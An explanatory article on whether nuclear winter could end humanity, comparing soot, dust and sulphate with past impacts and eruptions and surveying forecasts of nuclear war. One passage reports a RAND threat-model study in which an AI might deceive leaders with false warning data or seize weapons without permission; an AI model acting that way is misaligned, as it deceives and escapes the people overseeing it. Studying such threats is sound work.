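Researchers have done little since then to measure how these dangers would interact. Vilhelmsson and Baum write that plague, typhus, malaria, dysentery and cholera could spread, and that ultraviolet light, dirty water and conflict could also cause harm. They note that the world has had no comparable cooling since it built modern public health systems, so there are no data to calibrate a forecast. They estimate that public health spending on nuclear winter is about zero.

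Even if five separate dangers each killed 90 percent of the people who survived the others, 82,000 of today's 8.2 billion people would remain. A sixth would leave 8,200. Each danger would have to be that deadly everywhere, including on remote islands. Interactions between the dangers make this less far-fetched. A starving person, for example, is more likely to die of an infection that a healthy person would survive.

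The dangers would not all peak at the same time or in the same place. Local fallout would come down near the targets in the first days, the worst cold would hit the north over the next few years, and ultraviolet light would become dangerous only after the soot had thinned. Disease would spread fastest in crowded camps and cities and would reach isolated groups much less easily. An island in the far south could escape the worst of several of these dangers.

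The war could also kill people in other ways. A commenter on the online essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agreed that nuclear war was not a direct extinction risk but warned that it could lead to the release of biological weapons while wrecking the defences against them. A contagious engineered disease could reach places that the cold had spared. Climate and crop models do not include these deaths, or deaths from fighting over land that could still grow food.

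### Larger arsenals and shared errors

The case against extinction depends on today's arsenals, but governments could rebuild them to their size in the 1980s, when they held almost six times as many warheads. Designers could also alter warheads to make fallout last longer, as a participant in an online discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* pointed out.

Soot would not increase in proportion to the number of warheads, because there would be less left to burn with each new strike. Toon's group assumes 11 tonnes of fuel per person, about 2 percent of which becomes soot. On those assumptions, burning everything that 8.2 billion people own and use would produce about 1,800 Tg of soot, twelve times the amount in the usual full-scale scenario. But attackers would have to burn the villages as well as the cities to produce that much, and the assumptions may overstate the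 fuel in poorer countries.

Even doubling the soot from 150 to 300 Tg could make a nuclear winter more dangerous, depending on which estimate of the remaining light is right. By the simple formula for optical depth, 150 Tg spread evenly would let through about 13 percent of direct sunlight from overhead, and 300 Tg would let through less than 2 percent. Almost no crop could grow in so little light. But on the National Academies' curve, sunlight never falls below about a third of normal, which would make additional soot much less dangerous. Few simulations go beyond 150 Tg, so the evidence is weakest for the wars most likely to threaten everyone.

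The refuge estimates also share a source. Boyd and Wilson, and Wilson and colleagues, took their loss estimates for the largest war from the famine study, which used one climate model and one crop model. If those models were wrong about the far south, every refuge on the list could fail at once.

Shared errors matter because scattered groups protect the species only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If 100 isolated groups each had a 90 percent chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000. But if there were a 10 percent chance that the cold was far worse everywhere than the models predict, and bad enough to kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that extinction depends much more on whether the models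 share a large mistake than on the bad luck of any one group.

The estimates would have to be very wrong for nuclear winter to kill everyone. After 150 Tg of soot, Australia's estimated output would have to fall by another 77 percent before the country could no longer feed its present population. Even after a further 99 percent fall, there would be food for about 1.1 million people, if it reached them. The famine study estimates a 99.7 percent loss for Russia, so losses this large are possible in the models. Australia would suffer the same loss only if the models were badly wrong about how much the southern oceans moderate the cold.

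Sagan thought people should be modest about such judgements. In 1985, Soviet experts put the chance of a reactor meltdown at Chernobyl at 1 in 10,000 per year, and it happened the next year. He asked how anyone could then be sure that the consequences of a nuclear war would fall short of the worst case. The example is a good reason to distrust very small estimates of risk, but it does not show whether nuclear winter models underestimate or overestimate the effects. They could overestimate them, since much of the smoke might never reach the stratosphere. According to Toon, nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no US federal agency has set up a research programme to reduce such uncertainties.

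### Could someone do it on purpose?

In 2025, RAND examined whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or gases that heat the planet. Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

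The team considered three ways AI might start a nuclear war. A government might build AI into its launch decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or false warning data, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The team could not rule out extinction through disease, and it judged heat-trapping gases a true extinction threat.

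Vermeer gives three reasons for the result on nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and too widely spread for explosions to reach them all. All the warheads in the world could not irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if an attacker chose the places with the most fuel, the fires would make less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

The first two reasons are strong for today's arsenals. The third is weaker, because it compares the sizes of two disasters without establishing how much darkness people could survive. RAND's study is still useful because it assumes an attacker who wants to kill everyone and can launch all of the world's warheads, more than 12,000. Governments at war would have other aims and would probably use far fewer. If even the attack RAND considered would probably leave survivors, a nuclear war between governments should leave more. However, RAND's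 conclusion does not cover much larger arsenals, and failing to find a way to cause extinction does not prove that none exists.

The team was more worried about combinations of threats. An engineered disease might cause extinction without killing more than 99 percent of people itself if an attacker also aimed nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. The team also warned that a much smaller population without modern society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The same would be true after a war that people started by themselves. If the last few thousand people all lived on one coast, a single epidemic, tsunami or failed harvest could kill them, even after they had survived the nuclear winter.

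## How does it compare with an asteroid impact or a supervolcano?

Parts of the planet have gone dark and cold before, and some of those episodes left traces in rock, ice and written records. The best known followed an asteroid impact 66 million years ago, and large volcanic eruptions have caused milder ones. People lived through the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, and through the "year without a summer" that followed the eruption of Tambora in 1815. Scientists can use these events to test climate models and to see what living things can survive. None of them exactly matches nuclear winter, mainly because different particles blocked the light.

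### Soot, sulphate and rock dust

Soot absorbs sunlight, and the heat lifts it higher. Volcanoes dim the sun mainly with sulphate, tiny droplets of sulphuric acid that form when sulphur dioxide gas reacts with oxygen and water vapour. The droplets absorb very little light but scatter some of it back to space, while much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. They also warm much less than soot does, so sunlight doesn't lift them far.

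Rock dust mostly scatters light, though iron-rich dust also absorbs a good deal. How long it stays up depends on grain size. Toon, Bardeen and Garcia (2016), in *Designing global climate and atmospheric chemistry simulations*, estimated what the impact of 66 million years ago put into the air, using the thin layer of debris it left worldwide. Beads of once-molten rock about 0.2 millimetres across fell within days. Fragments smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre could have stayed up for a year or more, but nobody has directly measured how many there were.

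It takes very different amounts of asteroid dust, volcanic sulfur and soot to cause the same cooling. Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, simulated the dust from a medium-sized asteroid striking land. Bennu is about 500 metres across and has a 1-in-2,700 chance of hitting the Earth in 2182. In the simulations, 400 Tg of dust cooled the planet by 4°C. Dai and Timmermann compared this with earlier simulations of the Toba supereruption and of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which gave about the same cooling.

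| Material | Main effect on sunlight | Mass that cools the Earth by about 4°C | Time in the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot | absorbs it | 27 Tg | 37% left after roughly 4 to 9 years |
| Rock dust | scatters it | 400 Tg | under 10% left after 2 years |
| Sulphur dioxide, which becomes sulphate | scatters it | 2,000 Tg | typically one to several years |

By these figures, a tonne of soot cools the planet about 15 times as much as a tonne of dust and about 75 times as much as a tonne of sulphur dioxide. The ratios are rough because the figures come from different models.

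As more dust or sulphate enters the atmosphere, each added tonne has less effect. In Dai and Timmermann's simulations, 400 Tg of dust clumped and settled sooner than 100 Tg did. They cite a simulation of the much larger impact 66 million years ago, in which 99 percent of two million Tg of dust settled within three months. Sulphate droplets also grow larger when there are more of them, and larger droplets scatter less light per tonne. A very large eruption therefore cools the planet much less than one would expect from its size.

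All three materials last much longer in the stratosphere than below it. A big eruption or impact throws its material straight there, but smoke from a burning city might not rise that high.

### The impact of 66 million years ago

An asteroid about 10 km across struck what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico, near the village of Chicxulub. About 75 percent of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Toon and colleagues put the asteroid's mass at about 1.4 trillion tonnes and its speed at 20 km per second, which gives an energy of

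½ × 1.4 × 10^15 kg × (20,000 m/s)² = 2.8 × 10^23 joules

or about 68 million megatons of TNT. The 4,400 explosions in the best-known calculation for a full-scale nuclear war add up to 440 megatons, so the asteroid released roughly 150,000 times as much energy.

Toon and colleagues estimated from the debris layer that the asteroid impact produced 15,000 to 56,000 Tg of soot. That is about 100 to 370 times the 150 Tg that a full-scale nuclear war would produce, although the impact released 150,000 times as much energy. Most of the asteroid's energy went into breaking, melting and vaporising rock, whereas warheads aimed at cities would explode where fuel is densest. Explosive energy is therefore a poor guide to how dark the sky would get.

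Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous−Paleogene boundary*, put 15,000 Tg of soot into a climate model. In the simulation, almost no sunlight reached the ground for over a year. Land cooled by as much as 28°C and the oceans by up to 11°C, and freezing temperatures persisted in the mid-latitudes for three to four years. Oceans, coasts and parts of the tropics stayed above freezing. The hot soot also destroyed the ozone layer, so strong ultraviolet light reached the surface for about a year once the sky had cleared. The model was not designed for such extremes, and Bardeen told the university consortium UCAR that his team had to adjust it to handle a stratosphere more than 200°C warmer than normal.

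In this simulation the darkness ended abruptly. The impact had thrown a great deal of water into the stratosphere, and when the air there cooled, about five years later, the water condensed and washed out the remaining soot. A war would put much less water there. In simulations of a full-scale war, some of the soot is still aloft after ten years, so a war's smaller soot cloud might last longer than the asteroid's, though it would dim the light far less.

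### What killed the dinosaurs?

Scientists disagree about which material did most of the damage. Bardeen's group simulated only soot, according to CU Boulder's announcement of the study. The asteroid also vaporised thick beds of calcium sulphate in the Yucatán rock, which released sulphur.

Estimates of that sulphur since 1992 have ranged from 6,000 to 4.3 million Tg, nearly all from computer simulations of the impact. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, measured it in rocks instead. Sulphur from the Yucatán beds is unusually rich in a heavy isotope, sulphur-34. The researchers used measurements from five sites on land in North America, subtracted the sulphur normally present and scaled the excess up to the Earth's whole surface, which gave about 67,000 Tg, a fifth of the leading earlier estimate. Results from the five sites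 were fairly consistent, but all the sites lie within 4,300 km of the crater, so the estimate depends on the sulphur having spread evenly around the globe. Rodiouchkina and colleagues think that less sulphur meant a milder winter, which would help explain how a quarter of species survived.

*Causes and Climatic Consequences of the Impact Winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (2020), by Clay Tabor and colleagues, compared the effects of soot, sulphur and dust in one model. All three caused severe cold, but only soot blocked enough light to prevent photosynthesis for many months. The cold alone was probably not enough to cause a mass extinction, according to *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020), a news report on the study. Tabor thought the darkness explained a large part of the losses, because it killed the plants and algae that other life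 depended on.

Other researchers think dust caused the darkness, or doubt that it got so dark. In *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016) argued that the soot came from oil-rich rock at the impact site and that enough light remained for photosynthesis. They attributed the extinctions to cold in the middle and high latitudes and drought nearer the equator. If they are right, the effect on climate depended heavily on the rock the asteroid hit, much as the effect of a nuclear war would depend on the fuel in the cities that burned.

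### How far does the comparison with 150 Tg hold?

The asteroid's soot and a war's soot would act in broadly the same way, differing mainly in how much light they left. Photosynthesis stops when sunlight falls below about 1 percent of normal, according to UCAR's *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*. By the simple optical-depth formula, dimming an overhead beam that much would take about 335 Tg of soot spread evenly over the Earth, while 150 Tg would still let about 13 percent through.

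If darkness killed most of the species lost 66 million years ago, the usual full-scale war scenario would not reproduce the main cause of that extinction. Plants could keep growing in some places, although most harvests would fail long before photosynthesis stopped. The comparison is more worrying for wars that produce two or three times as much soot. In Bardeen's simulation of the asteroid impact, sunlight fell almost to zero. The National Academies' curve levels off at about a third of normal sunlight, so it must become inaccurate somewhere between 150 and 15,000 Tg of soot.

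Another set of impact simulations produced much less severe cooling. Kaiho and Oshima (2017), in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, simulated five amounts of soot in the stratosphere. Temperature and rainfall gradually recovered over the following ten years.

| Soot | Global cooling | Cooling on land | Loss of rainfall on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Tg | 0–0.5°C | 0–1°C | 0–15% |
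| 200 Tg | 2–3°C | 4–5°C | 25–50% |
| 500 Tg | 4–6°C | 6–9°C | 45–70% |
| 1,500 Tg | 8–10°C | 10–16°C | 65–80% |
| 2,600 Tg | 8–11°C | 10–18°C | 75–85% |

In this model, it takes about 1,500 Tg of soot to cool the planet by more than 8°C, ten times the 150 Tg that produces the same cooling in the American nuclear simulations. Kaiho and Oshima were studying the ancient impact, so their results don't directly test the nuclear forecasts, but they are the nearest thing to an independent check on the 150 Tg studies. The tenfold disagreement is a good reason to run the nuclear case in more models.

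An impact winter would also be temporary in today's climate. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* tested whether 200,000 Tg of sulphur dioxide could freeze the whole planet. The planet froze when the simulation began in the climate of the last ice age, but not when it began in the climate of the 1800s or a much warmer one. The test used about one and a half times as much sulphur as Rodiouchkina estimates the real impact released. The result fits the National Academies' finding that growing ice would not prolong a nuclear winter for centuries.

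### Comparing species losses

Kunio Kaiho, the geologist who led the soot studies, also compared nuclear war with past extinctions in *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* (2022). He considered four causes: temperature change, pollution, deforestation and soot that blocks sunlight. He used the relationship between the strength of each cause and the share of species lost in past crises to estimate future losses. He estimated that soot alone would eliminate 10 to 20 percent of animal species after a small nuclear war and 40 to 50 percent after a war between the United States and Russia. His figure for the asteroid impact was 70 percent.

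Kaiho then combined the four causes. On his most likely path for warming, pollution and deforestation, 12 to 14 percent of species would die out without a war and 28 to 31 percent with a major one. On his worst path, 23 to 33 percent would die out without a war and 43 to 51 percent with one. All of these are below the 60 percent he uses to define a major mass extinction.

Kaiho averages the losses from the four causes, so on his most likely path a major war eliminates fewer species (28 to 31 percent) than its soot would alone (40 to 50 percent). This is odd, because extra warming and deforestation would not save species from the cold. Adding the losses together might overstate the total, since some species would be vulnerable to several causes, but the combined loss should be at least as large as the largest single one.

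Kaiho's estimate for soot is also less certain than it looks, because he has only one past event linking soot to extinctions, the asteroid impact, and must assume that life today would respond much as life did then. He took the cooling caused by soot from his work with Oshima, so a model with stronger cooling would presumably give higher losses. For ecosystems, the National Academies instead trace the effects step by step from the weapons through the fires to the climate.

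We could infer little about human survival from even a reliable count of lost species. The Oxford researchers Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall note that a large range, a large population and a varied diet all protect a species. Humans have all three advantages, which many of the species in Kaiho's totals lack entirely.

### Tambora and the year without a summer

Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, erupted on 10 April 1815 and put about 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The global average temperature fell by only 0.4 to 0.7°C, according to *Healthcare Settings and Infection Prevention*, a paper on the 1817 typhus epidemic in Tuscany. Land cooled more than the sea. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's land was 1.9°C cooler in 1816.

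Land cooled by almost the same amount, an average of 1.8°C, over the first five years in Jägermeyr's simulations of a war that makes 5 Tg of soot. By this measure, a small nuclear war could resemble several years like 1816 in a row.

Crops failed on several continents. Food prices rose, and the crop failures and political turmoil led to hunger and epidemics in Europe, the United States and China, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a study of rare global risks. Southeast Asia lost summer rain. *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification* puts the deaths worldwide at up to 105,000. Nobody can count them precisely because the weather was one of several causes of hunger and disease. The bad year killed people on the other side of the world from the volcano but did not bring down any large society.

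Tambora also offers some support for the idea of island refuges. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* examined 31 large, populated islands. Every island with weather records had unusual weather between 1815 and 1817, and food production suffered on at least eight of the twelve islands where it was documented. But the islands generally cooled less than continental areas at the same latitude, as nuclear winter models also predict for New Zealand and other islands.

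Climate scientists now use the Tambora eruption as a standard case for comparing models. It is useful for testing how land, oceans and rainfall respond to weaker sunlight, although few direct measurements exist from the time. It cannot be used to test how much soot a fire makes or whether sunlight would lift that soot into the stratosphere, so a model that reproduced the climate of 1816 perfectly could still be wrong about a nuclear winter.

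### Toba

Toba erupted between 2,800 and 5,300 cubic kilometres of magma within about two weeks, roughly a thousand times as much as Pinatubo did in 1991. In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that the Toba eruption had caused a volcanic winter that nearly wiped out humanity. They pointed to genetic signs that the human population had once been very small.

Estimates of the sulphur Toba released range from 100 to 9,000 Tg, so researchers have had trouble working out how cold it got after the eruption. Recent estimates from polar ice put the sulphur at about 200 Tg, or about 400 Tg of sulphur dioxide. That would be only about seven times as much as Tambora released, and a fifth of the amount in the simulations that cooled the planet by about 4°C.

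Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, found the clearest evidence yet of that limited impact in the mud of Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. The mud gains one dark layer and one pale layer each year, and a band of Toba's ash 0.3 millimetres thick marks the eruption. Pale layers consist mostly of the shells of algae called diatoms, which bloom when cool, windy weather stirs nutrients up from deep water. The first pale layer after the ash is thick, a sign that the lake mixed deeply, and the next dark layer is thin, a sign that little rain washed soil into the water. By the third year the lake was back to normal.

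The team used the same mud to estimate the most that Toba could have cooled the region. Cooling of about 2°C would have mixed the lake to the bottom and disturbed the mud's fine layers, but these were intact. They concluded that Toba cooled the region by less than 1°C, and probably by no more than about 0.5°C, and that the drought lasted less than two years. Many ordinary climate changes in the surrounding centuries were as large.

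One lake near the equator cannot show what happened in Europe or northern Asia, where a volcanic winter would probably have been colder. The 0.5°C figure also rests on the assumption that the chemical changes in the mud were roughly proportional to the cooling. But other evidence also suggests that the eruption's effects were limited. People lived in South Africa before and after it. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for a region much closer to the volcano. Most great apes also show no sign of a population crash at the time.

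Some researchers still think that Toba did serious harm. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* reports a gap in the region's archaeological record between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and names Toba as a possible cause. But a gap of 20,000 years is hard to attribute to a single eruption, and the climate may have been hostile for other reasons. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* uses ash layers in the sea floor to argue that the main phase consisted of about six eruptions over some 10,000 years. If so, each would have released less sulphur than a single giant eruption.

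We can learn almost nothing from the Toba eruption about whether people could live through a decade in which the world was 8°C colder. Small groups of foragers evidently came through a short drought and slight cooling in Africa. Toba is often cited as proof that humans can survive a global winter, but that proof gets weaker as researchers find more evidence that its winter was mild.

### How often do such events happen?

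An eruption of Tambora's size or larger happens about 1.6 times per thousand years, so the chance of one in any century is roughly one in six. Much larger eruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, are rarer, but estimates of the average gap between them differ by a factor of about 65. One estimate is 1.1 million years, and a more recent one is 17,000 years.

Asteroids at least 1 km across hit Earth about every 500,000 to 700,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about every 6 million years. An impact that blocks enough light to severely disrupt photosynthesis may happen only about once every 15 million years. Paleontologists count five major mass extinctions and 13 smaller ones in the past 541 million years. Astronomers can see many asteroids coming and might one day deflect one.

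Adding up the dangers on such a list would not give the total natural risk to humanity, because the list might be incomplete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided this problem by starting from how long humans have already survived. If a species faces the same small risk of extinction, μ, every year, its chance of lasting t years is

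e^(−μt)

Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 10 percent. At 1 in 14,000, it would be about one in a million. The researchers therefore think the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If they count the whole two-million-year history of the human genus, the probable limit drops to 1 in 870,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower.

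One objection is that a species' long survival might only show that it was lucky. If intelligence takes a long time to produce science, any species that can ask this question will have survived for a long time, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answered with a model in which the ability to do science arises by chance. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year and science takes a million years to arise on average. Nearly every species would die out before developing science. The few that succeeded would typically have done so within about a thousand years, because hardly any species would last much longer. Humans have a far longer history than that. In this model, allowing for the bias raises the upper limits by less than a factor of two.

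The answer fails if a species always needs about 200,000 years to develop science, because any species able to study its past would then have lasted that long, whatever the risk. The researchers find such a fixed schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing seems to have depended partly on chance. The researchers' upper limits on the risk also fit the fossil record of other mammals and of extinct human species, which isn't biased by our own survival.

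This argument covers only dangers that are no greater now than when early humans faced them. It cannot cover nuclear winter, because nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945. The same formula, applied to the 81 years since then, rules out at the 10 percent level only an extinction risk above about 2.8 percent a year. That upper limit is about 2,500 times higher than the one for natural causes.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risks people create are greater than the natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their highest upper limit for all natural causes combined. The one in a thousand is an assumption, so the example shows only that a small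 chance of extinction from nuclear war would be enough to make the nuclear risk larger. Natural and human dangers can also combine, for instance if a government mistook a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

The table's figures for asteroids and nuclear wars come from simulations. Its cooling figures are the largest drops in global average temperature, except where they are for a named region.

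| Cause | How often | Cooling | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption of Tambora's size or larger | about every 600 years | 0.4–0.7°C (1.9°C on land) after Tambora | about 3 years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 km³ | every 17,000 to 1.1 million years | about 0.5°C in eastern Africa after Toba, around 4°C worldwide in some models | under 2 years in eastern Africa |
| Asteroid of about 500–700 m striking land | no firm figure; 1 km asteroids strike every 500,000–700,000 years | 1.6–4.0°C | more than 4 years |
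| Asteroid of about 10 km | less often than every 6 million years | up to 28°C on land and 11°C at sea | over a year of darkness, 3–4 years of frost in the mid-latitudes |
| Regional nuclear war, 5 Tg of soot | no record to count from | 1.4°C | about a decade |
| Full-scale nuclear war, 150 Tg of soot | no record to count from | more than 8°C | at least a decade |

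## How likely is it, and where does it rank among the dangers?

Unlike asteroid impacts and supereruptions, nuclear war has no long record from which to work out a rate, so an estimate of the risk from nuclear winter has to rest largely on judgement. It helps to split the risk into three chances that people can argue about separately:

chance of extinction = chance of a nuclear war × chance that the war puts a given mass of soot aloft × chance that this much soot kills everyone

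Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war this century, a 10 percent chance that such a war would put 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, and a 1 percent chance that 150 Tg would end humanity. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. These inputs are invented for illustration. The table gives a low and a high value for each input and shows how the result changes when only that input changes.

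| Input | Low | Middle | High | Resulting chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war this century | 5% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| 150 Tg of soot aloft, given a war | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Extinction, given 150 Tg | 0.001% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 |

Doubling any one of the three inputs doubles the risk, but informed people can disagree more about some inputs than others. In the table, the chance of war varies by a factor of 10, and the chance that everyone dies varies by a factor of 10,000. The risk is 1 in 200 million with every input at its low value and 1 in 40 with every input at its high value.

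The calculation covers only one amount of soot. A full estimate would repeat it for every amount a war might produce and add the results, and rare extreme cases could matter a lot. If a war had only a 1 percent chance of producing 300 Tg, but that much soot had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, that case would add another 1 in 10,000 and double the total.

Halving the chance of war would halve the risk of extinction whatever the true values of the other two inputs. A government can therefore decide that preventing war is worthwhile without settling the dispute over soot.

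### How people estimate the chance of a nuclear war

Forecasters usually start with how often an event has happened before. In 2022, 77 years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, some counted the bombings as one event, which gives a rate of 1.3 percent a year, and some as two, which gives 2.6 percent. Others counted zero, either because neither bombing killed a tenth of humanity or because they thought the Second World War too exceptional to count. One team noted that such choices can change the answer by a factor of ten or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

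Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, but that does not mean the risk is zero. Some forecasters use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of an event that has not happened in n years at about 3/n. For the 81 years since 1945, that is about 3.7 percent. The historical record therefore rules out only very high risks and can't distinguish a yearly chance of 1 percent from one of 0.001 percent.

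Some forecasters also use near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis or the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be an error. They multiply the number of incidents per year by the chance that each would have led to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the 1962 crisis at between one in three and even, and at those odds the crisis alone adds 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year when spread over 81 years. If the true odds were one in a hundred, it adds about 0.01 percent. Nobody can check which is right, people disagree about which incidents to include, and governments may still be keeping some secret.

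After Russia invaded Ukraine, a group of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 percent, according to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on their forecasts. They judged this similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War, and thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely route to escalation. If the risk stayed at 0.35 percent a year, the chance of such a war within a century would be about 30 percent.

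Researchers have also surveyed experts several times. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey and collects the results of earlier ones. Comparing them requires converting a chance P over n years into a yearly chance, 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.7% |
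| 2005, 79 security experts | a nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2024, 110 experts | more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | the same | 1% | 0.05% |

Superforecasters are people whose past predictions about world events have been unusually accurate. The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The 2005 question would cover a single terrorist bomb, while the 2015 question requires more than about 80 million deaths. None of the forecasts has been proved wrong. The experts in 2005, for example, gave an 80 percent chance that no attack would come within ten years, and none came.

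Members of the public gave a median of 10 percent in the 2024 survey. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1 to 18.5 percent. Those with high estimates cited wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control, while those with low estimates cited eight decades without nuclear use and argued that leaders have strong reasons to avoid it.

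The median expert in the survey also saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Six policies together, including a secure network for leaders to talk during a crisis, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, the median expert thought. If the policies halved the chance of wars of every size, they would also halve the risk of extinction, by the product above.

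### Why the estimates are so far apart

In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. To find out why such forecasts differ, researchers held three workshops in 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes. Altogether 36 experts considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could climb five steps:

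- another 100 people die
- the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- the adversary explodes a nuclear weapon in the region
- the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- the adversary strikes a US state with one

Someone who thinks each of five steps in an escalation has a 10 percent chance of following the one before will put the chance of all five at 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Someone who puts each step at 1 percent will get 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. In one of the China crises, the participants' estimates of the chance of a strike on a US state differed by a factor of about 10^20.

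The participants could also let a crisis skip steps, and they disagreed about the most likely route. In one North Korean crisis, one expert was almost certain that any strike on the United States would follow directly from the opening incident, while another was certain that it would come through all five steps. The participants' fields of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

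About two-thirds of the answers did agree that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use, less likely to stop after an American reply, and least likely to reach a US state. If that is right, most nuclear wars would start few city fires, and a very large soot injection would be much less likely than a nuclear war. But the definition of first use included a test explosion outside the country's own territory, so some of the wars counted would have killed nobody.

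Even the form of the question can change the answer. In a public survey connected with the institute's 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's forecasters less, because they were more used to thinking about probabilities. The size of the effect still suggests that many people have no stable opinion about very small risks.

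Leaders act on such numbers anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 percent chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate reportedly prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia. The chance of a full-scale nuclear war that year could still have been far lower, because the estimate applied only if the encirclement happened, and even then Russia might have used only a few small weapons.

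### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison of nuclear war with other threats to humanity comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked in teams, read one another's arguments and could win money for accurate and persuasive forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and its later account of the nuclear results give these median forecasts for the period to 2100.

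| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction was 0.01 percent, well below their figure for nuclear war.

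The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but they thought extinction through nuclear war was seven times as likely. The institute suggested that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. The teams' notes support this. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one at all. Some forecasters also suspected that researchers who campaigned for arms control had exaggerated the effect.

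Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely it thought a nuclear catastrophe was to cause extinction. The result is about 2 percent for the superforecasters and 7 percent for the experts. Both look high, since studies of refuges found that Australia could feed several times its own population after 150 Tg of soot. The definition explains part of this, because it counts humanity as extinct if only 4,000 people survive, even though they might recover. The estimate is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

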